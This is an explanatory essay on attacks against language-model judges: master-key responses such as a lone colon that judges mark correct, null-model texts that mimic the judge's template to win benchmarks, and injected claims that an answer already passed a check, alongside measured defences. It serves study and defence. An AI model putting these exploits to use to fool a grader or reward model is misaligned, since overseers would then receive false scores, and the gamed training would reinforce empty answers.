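# What Successful Attacks on Automatic Judges Reveal About the Concept the Judges Compute

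## What does an automatic judge do, and what would count as judging by the right concept?

An automatic judge is a language model that grades or compares the answers of other language models. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread from 2023 on because human grading is slow and expensive, and a program that checks for one correct string cannot grade a travel blog post or an explanation of inflation. A judge may need only a prompt containing the question, the answer, some criteria and a request for a verdict. Some judges also get special training.

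Judges often agree closely with people, but some of the same judges accept answers that contain nothing. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured both on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Five of the researchers marked 500 ordinary answers to mathematical and general questions by hand. The model's verdicts agreed with their majority verdict at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also gave the judge a single colon as the answer to each of the 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. It marked the colon correct 90.8% of the time, even though the prompt contained the right answer to every problem and told the judge to reject any unclear or incomplete solution.

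The judge's verdicts tracked correctness on the 500 ordinary answers but not on the colon. It may have been checking for something other than correctness, or for correctness in a way that fails on some inputs.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described three set-ups, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the same three. In single-answer grading the judge gets a question and one answer and returns a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison it gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In reference-based judging it also gets a correct answer to compare the response with. (Some judges rank longer lists, a mode that Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, count separately.)

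Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Reference answers help when the judge is bad at checking answers itself. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, it called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference, the count fell to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the misjudged problems when asked it separately, so inability to solve the problems doesn't fully explain the errors. This is part of why it is surprising that the colon was accepted even when the judge had a reference answer, which leaves it the least to work out.

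*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between using a judge's verdicts to evaluate models, to improve them and to build datasets. A leaderboard publishes the average verdict over a set of questions as a measure of quality. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, and the judge is called a reward model. In the simplest version, which Zhao and colleagues studied, YES is worth 1 and NO is worth 0, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever received a 1. A flaw in the judge that ordinary answers never trigger may do no harm on a leaderboard that nobody is gaming, but training reinforces any response that happens to exploit it.

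### What a judge would have to look at

Write the judge as a function:

$$J(x, y, r) \to v$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y$ the response, $r$ the reference if there is one, and $v$ the verdict, which may be a number, a label or a written assessment. In pairwise comparison, two responses replace the single $y$. The grading criteria stay fixed throughout.

Task fulfilment, meaning whether the response $y$ does what the instruction $x$ asked, depends on both $x$ and $y$. For example, the response "Canberra" fulfils "What is the capital of Australia?" but not "What is the capital of Austria?". Surface markers, such as length, bullet points, a confident tone and a stock opening phrase, depend on $y$ alone, so a reader could check them without seeing the instruction. A judge whose verdict depends only on surface markers must therefore give "Canberra" the same mark for both questions, and must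 get one of them wrong.

Some instructions require surface features. One question in MT-Bench, the test set that Zheng and colleagues built, has the model start every sentence with the letter A. Anyone can check this from the response alone, but it matters only because the instruction requires it.

When the judge has a reference answer $r$, correctness depends mostly on whether the final answer in $y$ means the same thing as $r$, with $x$ establishing what the answer is about. A colon doesn't mean the same thing as any number. It also has hardly any of the surface features of a good answer, such as length, politeness or a clear layout. Rewarding those features therefore doesn't obviously explain the arithmetic result, although it may explain other attacks.

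### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem decades earlier, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They usually checked a test by correlating its scores with an outside criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that this check isn't enough when no available criterion is fully adequate. The investigator then has to ask which constructs, or attributes the test should reflect, account for the variation in the scores.

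Suppose, in their example, that test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and the correlation fits both explanations. To distinguish them, the investigator could threaten the students' finances instead of their grades, since the two explanations predict different results in that case. Negligible correlations between test scores and vocational aims would also count against the ambition explanation.

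Cronbach and Meehl added that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is used to check. They imagined a psychiatrist who rates a patient as "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. For automatic judges, the criterion is usually human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that early studies validated judges mainly by their correlation with such ratings, which researchers had often collected with vague or inconsistent instructions.

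*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names two general threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may also depend on something outside the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). One form of the second threat is construct-irrelevant easiness, where extraneous clues let people score well without the ability being tested. A judge that accepts a colon as a solution is a similar case, although the fault is in the marking and not in the question.

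Messick also held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The 500-answer result, for example, is decent evidence for using Qwen2.5-72B to grade natural outputs, the answers models produce when nothing pushes them to exploit the judge. It is much weaker evidence for using the same verdicts as training rewards, because a model in training may drift away from such answers.

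*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary into machine learning. It separates reliability (whether the same input gets the same score again) from validity (whether the score is right), and it treats validity as a matter of degree. Two aspects of validity are relevant to judges. Convergent validity is agreement with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity fails when the scores pick up some other construct. One of the paper's cases is software that selected patients for extra care by predicted cost, assuming that patients who needed more care would cost more. But patients with poor access to care had cost less for the same need, and in the system that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Comparing the score with another cost-based score would not have revealed this fault.

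In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a judge's verdict to stay the same under edits that leave the construct (the concept being measured) alone, and to change under edits that alter it. Repeatability isn't enough, they note, because a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly repeatable. *Intervention*, a chapter in the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement, describes validity in causal terms. Differences in the construct should produce the differences in scores, and anything else that affects the scores is a threat to validity, such as the order in which a pairwise judge sees two answers.

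### The concept a judge computes

"The concept a judge computes" can mean the rule that best describes the judge's verdicts over all inputs, including rare ones. In this sense, a judge can compute a concept without understanding it, just as a thermostat computes "below 20 degrees".

The words "all inputs" matter most, as two made-up rules for a reference-based judge show. Rule A accepts a response if its final answer matches the reference. Rule B accepts a response unless it states a final answer that conflicts with the reference. Nearly all ordinary responses state a final answer, and on those the two rules give identical verdicts, so measuring agreement on them can't show which rule a judge follows. A response containing only a colon states no final answer, so A rejects it and B accepts it.

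"Best" is harder to define. Any rule fits any judge if the list of exceptions can be long enough, and a lookup table of every verdict would fit perfectly but explain nothing. The best rule therefore has to balance brevity and accuracy, and people can disagree about when "rule A with exceptions" should give way to "rule B". Counting how often each rule matches the judge across all possible inputs won't resolve this, because nonsense strings vastly outnumber sensible answers and would determine the result.

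### Two numbers and the inputs behind them

The false positive rate is the share of wrong or empty responses that a judge accepts. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what would be expected by chance. The table shows an invented set of 500 ordinary answers, with numbers chosen to reproduce a kappa of 0.88.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say correct | 235 | 15 | 250 |
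| People say wrong | 15 | 235 | 250 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 500 |

The judge accepts 15 of the 250 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 6%. It agrees with people on 470 of 500 answers, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.94. Judge and people each accept half the answers, so two raters who accepted at random at those rates would still agree half the time, and $p_e$ is 0.5. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.88$$

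Correcting for chance matters when one outcome dominates. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with humans over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That figure is raw agreement. On an evenly split two-way choice, 80% would be a kappa of 0.6.

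If we add ten answers that are just a colon to the 500, and the judge accepts nine of them, its false positive rate on the colons is 90%. Its rate on all the wrong answers is 24 out of 260, about 9%, and kappa falls only from 0.88 to 0.85. If the set contains no colons, kappa can't reflect the problem at all. The 500 answers that Zhao and colleagues marked came from a smaller Qwen model answering the questions normally. Their two findings about the judge are compatible because each describes it on a different set of inputs.

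### Four diagnoses

At least four things could lead a judge to accept an answer that answers nothing, and they predict different results in further tests.

The judge may mistake one part of its input for another. It receives the criteria, question, response and reference as one continuous text. In the general prompt that Zhao and colleagues used, the response sits between the question and the reference, so when the response is only a colon, the next substantial text is the reference, which contains the correct answer. A judge that mistook the reference for the response would apply the right standard to the wrong text. If this is the cause, marking the boundaries between the parts more clearly should prevent most of the errors.

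The judge may instead make the wrong comparison. It distinguishes the texts but checks a relation other than the one requested, such as whether the reference is a good answer to the question, or whether anything in the response contradicts the reference, as in rule B. Clearer boundaries between the texts would help such a judge little, but removing one of the texts from the prompt might change its verdicts a lot.

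Under surface scoring, the verdict depends only on features of the response. In an early example, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each chose the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 chose it in 2. If surface scoring explains a judge's failures in general, the same features should improve the verdict under many different instructions, and on natural outputs as well as in attacks.

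The remaining diagnosis is adversarial fragility, in which the judge tracks the construct but fails at isolated points on specially made inputs. The failures should then be scattered and have little in common, small changes to the input should remove them, and ordinary verdicts should be unaffected. A 90% acceptance rate for a common punctuation mark seems hard to reconcile with isolated failures. However, a lone colon is a very rare answer to an arithmetic problem, so the failure may still be isolated.

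Several of these explanations can hold at once, and a colon may succeed for a different reason than a padded list does. Wrong comparison and surface scoring are both construct failures, because the verdicts systematically track something other than the construct. Fragility is not a construct failure. Misreading is harder to classify. A consistent misreading is part of the rule that best describes the verdicts, so on the modest definition it counts against the judge's concept, but a new prompt layout could fix it without changing the model.

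## Did the constant response that topped the leaderboards show that judges reward the look of a good answer?

A null model is a program that returns the same text whatever the question. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that null models matched or beat the scores of the best real systems on three popular benchmarks. The judge was GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023. The texts that failed in the same study suggest that the null models scored well because the judge became confused about which text it was supposed to be judging, rather than because it rewarded the look of a good answer.

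### The benchmarks and the attacker

All three benchmarks are cheap substitutes for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous answers, and they predict its rankings well. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.98 between their version of AlpacaEval and the Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, reports 98.6% agreement with the Arena's rankings.

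AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, the judge compares the candidate's answer with one from GPT-4-1106-preview and returns a single letter for the better one. According to *JudgeArena* (2026), which reimplements the three benchmarks, the score uses the probability of each letter, not just the letter chosen. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. The headline figure is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the raw rate would be if both answers were equally long.

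On Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge drafts its own answer to each of 500 prompts, then compares the candidate's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-level scale. On MT-Bench, the 80-question set from Zheng and colleagues (a different Zheng), the judge scores each answer on its own from 1 to 10. The null-model study used only the first turn of each MT-Bench conversation.

| Benchmark | Best verified model, before October 2024 | Null model, hand-written text | Null model, after automatic search |
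|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is well within the margin of error. An unverified AlpacaEval entry had reached 78.5%, and its raw win rate of 77.6% was slightly above the null model's 76.9%.

The attacker knew the judging forms, which the benchmarks publish, and could send queries to the judge, but had no access to its internal parameters. Zheng, Pang and colleagues treated the test questions as private and tuned their texts on a public set of other instructions, so the texts couldn't contain hidden answers. They assumed that human raters would never prefer such a text, but did not test this.

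### The texts that failed

The researchers first had ChatGPT write dozens of texts meant to persuade the judge, sixteen of which are listed in the paper. Two of these are direct instructions to name a particular winner. The others contain self-praise or claims to meet the grading criteria, and one has a tick beside each criterion. With GPT-4 as the judge, these texts had win rates below 1%.

The text that won 76.8% was also hand-written, but it contained no argument for its own quality. It imitated the layout of the judge's form to make the submission seem to end early and be followed by a different comparison, with an invented instruction and outputs. According to the researchers, the judge treated this fake comparison as the real one.

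Several other results in the paper fit that account. Two simplified versions of the text, with less of the form's layout, had win rates of 16.9% and 38.8%. Three earlier attacks, adapted to the null-model setting, all stayed at or below 0.6%. Two of them search automatically for effective words without imitating the form. Search achieved almost nothing against GPT-4 without the right layout, though it added about ten points to a text that already had it.

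A judge that scored surface markers should have ranked the self-praising texts above the winning one. They were fluent, confident and tidy, while the winning text was a jumble of headings and blank fields that didn't look like a good answer to any question.

This is evidence against a simple surface-marker account, in which sounding good is enough, but weaker evidence against a more careful one. The self-praising texts were a few sentences long at most, while the GPT-4 Turbo answers they competed with averaged about 2,000 characters, so a judge that scored only length and detail would also have rejected them. A long, well-organised essay on some fixed irrelevant subject would have been a better test, but none of the sixteen was like that. Length and formatting may therefore still sway the judge when it compares two real answers, and that question needs evidence from ordinary answers.

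The claim that the judge misread its input is an inference from which texts worked and which didn't. On AlpacaEval the judge returns one letter and no reasons, so nobody can check directly which text it took for the submission.

### Two routes to a win

AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers, so the constant response had to win from either position. Zheng, Pang and colleagues explain its wins differently for each position.

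When the null model's text came last, the judge apparently interpreted the prompt as an instruction to output nothing, followed by two blank outputs that complied equally well. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever output came first, and the counterfeit form had given the first blank the null model's label. Here the verdict relied on a preference for the first position, which has nothing to do with task fulfilment. That preference does limited harm in ordinary use, because random ordering spreads it over both models, but the attack used it to win reliably.

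When the null model's text came first, the rival's real answer appeared after the fake instruction. The rival had supposedly been told to stay silent, so its several paragraphs looked like a failure to follow that instruction. The judge chose the blank answer, whereas a judge that went by looks would have chosen the full one. If this explanation is right, the judge was checking something close to task fulfilment, but against the wrong instruction.

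MT-Bench offers a partial check on how much position mattered. Its judge doesn't compare the response with a rival answer, so a preference for the first position can't help. A hand-written text modeled on that benchmark's format still scored 7.75 out of 10.

Some recent judges are still sensitive to the order in which they see the answers. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, showed judges 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench in both orders. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its verdict on 29.3% of them and GPT-5.6 without reasoning on 9.7%. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning switched on changed theirs on between 1.4% and 2.6%.

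### What the length correction added

Part of the headline figure doesn't come from the judge at all. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's preferences and then remove the effect of length. In simplified form, the estimated probability that the judge prefers the candidate is

$$q = \mathrm{logistic}\big(m + \phi \tanh(\Delta) + d\big)$$

Here $m$ is the quality of the candidate model relative to the baseline, and $d$ is the difficulty of the instruction. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, scaled by its usual spread. The tanh function flattens at −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph has less effect than the one before. Setting the middle term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

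Correcting for length is fair to a real model that writes concisely. The null model's text was also short, so the regression attributed some of its losses to brevity and raised its win rate to compensate. The correction raised the hand-written text's win rate from 59.5% to 76.8%, and nearly tripled that of the weakest simplified version, from 5.8% to 16.9%. But such a text isn't a short version of a proper answer, so it makes little sense to ask how it would have done at the length of one.

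Dubois and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem. When they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the strongest whole, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, and the leaderboard adopted that version. The penalty evidently didn't stop the null model from gaining.

The raw rates are therefore the ones to use for a question about the judge's concept. The hand-written text still beat the best verified model on raw rate, 59.5% to 51.3%.

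### Would a judge that understood the task be confused?

One could object that misreading and misjudging are not fully separate, because knowing how to grade includes knowing which text to grade. The real instruction was still at the top of the prompt, along with the form's explanation that two models had each produced an output. A person who understood the job would notice that one "answer" contained a second copy of the form and would mark it down for that.

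This has some merit, because a consistent misreading counts against the judge's concept under the definition used earlier. A benchmark that publishes its template and accepts text from strangers also needs a judge that can't be confused this way.

But a human marker can tell where the candidate's work ends, because it arrives on a separate sheet or in its own box on a screen. An automatic judge lacks this help, because whoever writes the answer can also write the marks that show where it ends. The same confusion also occurs outside grading. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows that language models identify who is speaking largely by how a text sounds, even when its label gives a different source. If the same weakness appears in models that are only reading web pages, it isn't much evidence about a judge's standard for a good answer.

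If the objection is right that a poor grasp of the task caused the confusion, judges that agree less with people should be easier to confuse. Zheng, Pang and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts with human preferences on ordinary answers, and tried the hand-written text on two of the same models.

| Judge | Agreement with human majority | Win rate of the hand-written text (length-controlled) |
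|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 56.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 76.8% |

The weakest judge almost never chose the text. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 matched human preferences about equally well, but their results on this text differed by 76 points. (The GPT-4 agreement figure comes from AlpacaEval's own records and may belong to a different version of the model.) The researchers suggest that the text works only on a judge that is good enough at following instructions to follow the fake ones in the text. Position may also explain part of the gap, since Llama-3-70B tended to favour the last output, which would have made the text fail in one of the two orders. Either way, susceptibility to this text is a poor guide to how well a judge evaluates ordinary answers.

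The open models were still vulnerable, though. With a prefix found by automatic search, the null model won 95.4% with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 95.1% with Llama-3-70B. The layout alone contributed almost nothing to these wins, and the searched prefix accounted for the rest, which looks more like adversarial fragility than misreading. The texts were also specific to the judge. The one tuned for GPT-4 won only 0.4% with GPT-3.5 as the judge, while the version without the tuned prefix won 13.5%. A null model can therefore get similar scores from two judges for different reasons.

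### Keeping the answer separate from the instructions

The original study includes one rough test of whether clearer boundaries would prevent the misreading. Adding a reminder to the judge's form that the first instruction takes priority cut the hand-written text's raw win rate from 59.5% to 42.6%, so the reminder helped but fell well short of fixing the problem.

Another defence, which randomly alters characters in the prompt, cut the attack's win rate to almost zero in two of its three variants. But altering just 1.25% of the characters also brought the win rate of GPT-4o's ordinary answers close to zero, so the drop is little evidence that the attack in particular is fragile.

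Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the original texts on judges from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing is an experiment by Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. They had three language models search for new constant texts that would fool seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and tested the best text from each search on fresh questions. With an ordinary prompt, the average success rates depended heavily on the kind of verdict:

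- In pairwise comparison on a newer Arena-Hard set, the texts beat a real answer between 0% and 10% of the time.
- In single scoring on MT-Bench, they got at least 5 out of 10 in 16% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 81% with Sonnet 4.6.
- In right-or-wrong grading of arithmetic with a reference answer, they passed in 28% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 89% with Qwen3-8B, the weakest judge.

The pairwise figures are far below those of 2024, which suggests that newer judges are harder to fool in this way. This isn't conclusive, because each search lasted only seven rounds and may not have found a text as well made as the original. Some searches found a very effective text and others found nothing.

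The single-scoring figures overstate how often the judge was fooled, for a different reason. The benchmark's software takes the first bracketed number in the judge's reply as the score. If the judge quotes a bracketed "10" from the submission before giving it a 1, the software records a 10. When Gros and Gleave changed the software to take the last number instead, success rates often fell sharply. In those cases, the judge had scored the submission correctly but the software had recorded the wrong number.

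In right-or-wrong grading, the successful texts typically repeated the passing verdict and claimed that some earlier check had confirmed the answer, or posed as an authority. Claims of quality had failed against GPT-4 in 2024, but there they had to beat a real answer, and here they had no competition. It isn't clear whether these judges mistook the claim for a message from the grading system or knew where it came from and believed it anyway. Only the former is misreading. (A bare colon, which can also pass this kind of grading, claims nothing at all and needs its own explanation.)

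Gros and Gleave ran the experiment mainly to test a way of separating the judged text from the instructions. Developers can present text to a model as the output of a software tool, a category that OpenAI's published rules give no authority. The researchers expected judges to be harder to fool when the submission arrived this way. Across 60 comparisons, attacks succeeded more often with the tool format in 29 and less often in one, with no clear difference in the other 30. In arithmetic grading, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 28% to 60%.

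The tool format changes two things at once, so that result is weaker evidence against the misreading diagnosis than it looks. The format marks where the submission begins and ends, and it presents the submission as the kind of text that models often learn to treat as fact. Gros and Gleave suspect that this second effect is why claims of an earlier check became more convincing. A warning in the instructions not to trust the submission did much better with GPT-5.4, cutting the attack success rate from 43% to 2%. The same warning barely helped Claude Haiku 4.5, where the rate fell from 57% to 52%.

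This unevenness is typical. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared attacks and defences across many judges and found that robustness depends heavily on both the prompt and the model, and that no defence was best in every respect. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of this separation and a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone. Researchers could use this method to measure how well a judge separates instructions from data, independently of the quality of its verdicts.

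Some current judges seem able to recognise that a message inside the submission comes from the submission. Subramanian attached a note to the worse of two answers, telling the evaluator that the answer had already passed a check. The judges' instructions said to ignore such claims. The note reversed between 0.4% and 2.3% of the correct verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, compared with 77.3% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note present, apparently because it counted the note as evidence against the answer. Nobody had tuned this simple note against these judges, so it was a much easier test than the text that fooled GPT-4.

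## Why do judges accept a "solution" that contains no solution?

The bare colon is one of ten contentless responses that Zhao and colleagues tested, and several judges accepted them more than half the time. The most likely explanation is that when a response contains no answer, the judge compares the reference with something else, such as the question or an answer it has worked out itself. There is fairly good evidence for this on maths problems but little on other subjects.

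### How often the master keys work

The researchers call these responses master keys. Four of the ten are nearly empty: a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three are English phrases that often open a solution, namely "Solution", "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The other three are Chinese, Japanese and Spanish counterparts of "Solution". None of them contains an answer, so a judge is wrong whenever it accepts one.

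Zhao and colleagues submitted each key as the response to about 18,000 questions from five sets. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic, MATH high-school problems and AIME competition problems. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover other fields and often have long written reference answers. The judge was always given the question, the response and the reference. All the general-purpose models received the same prompt, which told them to reply only with YES or NO.

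The table gives false positive rates in percent. The columns for the five sets show averages over the ten keys, and the last column shows the highest rate for any one key on any one set.

| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Overall average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
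| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |

LLaMA3-70B accepted a blank space as the solution to 95.1% of the AIME problems, its worst result. The commercial models' acceptance rates varied widely around their averages. Claude 4 Sonnet almost never accepted a key on Multi-subject RLVR, but it accepted a blank space for 57.7% of the MATH problems. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a comma 0.3% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time.

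A blank space has no layout, tone or stock phrase for a judge to reward, so rewarding surface features can't be the general explanation. It may still partly explain GPT-4o's results, since GPT-4o tended to accept the English phrases more often than the punctuation marks.

Some judges are much more sensitive to the exact wording than others. Qwen2.5-72B accepted each of the three foreign words on at least 77% of the GSM8K problems. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" on 40.1% of them, the Chinese word on 25.0%, the Spanish word on 1.9% and the Japanese word on 0.5%.

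Zhao and colleagues also used a program that measures similarity of meaning to search 1.5 million short texts for new keys, and tried six of the closest matches on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, "Let's do this step by step." succeeded 50.0% of the time and "mental process" 16.1%. "Solution:" succeeded 36.6% of the time, but "The solution" only 7.6%. The weakness therefore extends to phrases with similar meanings, although GPT-4o's verdicts vary a good deal among them.

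### The self-solving hypothesis

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet, when told to compare the response with the reference, sometimes solved the problem itself and compared the reference with its own result. They rarely saw other models do this openly, but they suggest that the same tendency explains why the larger Qwen judges accept so many master keys.

Suppose the problem is to find how many eggs there are in four boxes of twelve. The reference is 48 and the response is a colon. A self-solving judge works out that the answer is 48, finds that this matches the reference and replies YES. Its comparison is correct, but it should have compared the response, not its own answer, with the reference.

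Let $a(y)$ be the final answer stated in the response $y$, and let $s(x)$ be the judge's own answer to the question $x$. The judge is instructed to check whether $a(y) = r$, where $r$ is the reference. The self-solving judge instead checks whether $s(x) = r$. That comparison doesn't involve the response, so any response passes if the judge can solve the problem.

Taken literally, this explains too much. A judge that always worked this way would also accept every wrong answer to a problem it could solve, and Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on ordinary answers agree with people's far too well for that. The hypothesis needs a condition that Zhao and colleagues don't spell out. The judge must check the response when it states an answer, and fall back on its own answer when it doesn't:

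$$J(x,y,r) = \text{YES if } \begin{cases} a(y) = r & \text{when } y \text{ states an answer} \\ s(x) = r & \text{when } y \text{ states none} \end{cases}$$

Like Rule B, the made-up rule that accepts a response unless it states a conflicting answer, this one matches proper grading on ordinary responses.

Another difficulty is that these judges had to reply with a single word, so any solving had to happen inside the network before they replied. That is believable for a problem about four boxes of eggs but hard to believe for competition problems. Yet LLaMA3-8B, a small model from 2024, accepted an average of 82.0% of the master keys on AIME.

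But a judge doesn't have to solve a problem to compare the question with the reference. It could just check whether the reference looks like a reasonable answer to the question, which is much easier. For example, every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so almost any reference in that range looks reasonable. Self-solving and this plausibility check are both forms of wrong comparison, because both leave out the response. A self-solving judge should accept fewer master keys as problems get harder, since its own answer will more often be wrong and disagree with the reference, but there is no reason to expect the same decline from a judge that only checks plausibility.

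When judges give one-word verdicts, some have lower rates on AIME than on GSM8K and others have higher ones. Qwen2.5-72B's rate falls from 87.6% on GSM8K to 54.0% on AIME, and GPT-4o's also falls. The rates of the two LLaMA judges stay about level or rise slightly, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rises from 4.7% to 28.2%.

### Taking the question away

A judge can't solve a problem it hasn't seen, or check whether the reference suits it. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran two Qwen judges again with the question deleted from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. These are the average false positive rates in percent:

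| Question set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, the larger judge went from accepting most master keys to accepting none. This is the best evidence for wrong comparison, and it also counts against Rule B. A colon conflicts with nothing, with or without the question, so a judge that followed Rule B would have kept accepting it.

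On these problems, the judge also probably didn't mistake the reference for the response and compare the reference with itself, because it would then have found a match with or without the question. It could still have mistaken the reference for the response and graded it as an answer to the question. That error would also stop when the question is removed, so this test can't distinguish it from wrong comparison.

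The prompt for General-Verifier, a specialised judge, puts the reference before the response, with a heading over each, so the reference can't look like the response's continuation. It also tells the judge not to solve the question itself. General-Verifier still accepted a blank space for 66.8% of the MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

Zhao and colleagues did not report how often the judges still accepted correct answers when they removed the question, so some of the drop could come from judges becoming stricter about everything. The smaller Qwen judge also improved, although in their explanation it is a careful checker that doesn't solve problems itself. Either it too sometimes makes the wrong comparison, or removing the question helps for some additional reason.

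NaturalReasoning is the biggest exception. Qwen2.5-72B still accepted an average of 50.1% of the master keys there when the question was left out, so self-solving can't be the main cause of its errors on that set. The set's reference answers are often long passages, and the judge may have read such a passage as the body of a solution introduced by "Solution" or a colon. Nobody seems to have tested this. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question only for maths, because a judge of open-ended answers often needs the question to decide whether two of them mean the same thing.

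### Model size and room to think

Bigger judges are not reliably harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that the false positive rate went up, down and up again. They offer a guess about each stage:

- The 0.5B model compares the texts almost literally. It rejects master keys, but its agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary answers is barely above chance.
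- The 1.5B and 3B models notice loose similarities, such as a shared unit or symbol, and say YES too easily.
- The 7B and 14B models can make the comparison properly and mostly do.
- The 32B and 72B models are good enough at maths to solve the problem, and so they compare the reference with their own answer.

This explanation was made to fit one model family, and it does not fit LLaMA3-8B. That model is about the size of the careful Qwen models, but its average rate was 76.9%, almost as high as that of LLaMA3-70B.

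Letting judges reason in writing had a more informative effect. Earlier work had found that step-by-step reasoning made judges more accurate when they had no reference. Zhao and colleagues gave four judges a reference, asked them to explain their comparison before giving a verdict, and took the majority of five attempts. The table shows the average false positive rate in percent, first for a one-word verdict and then with reasoning and voting.

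| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |

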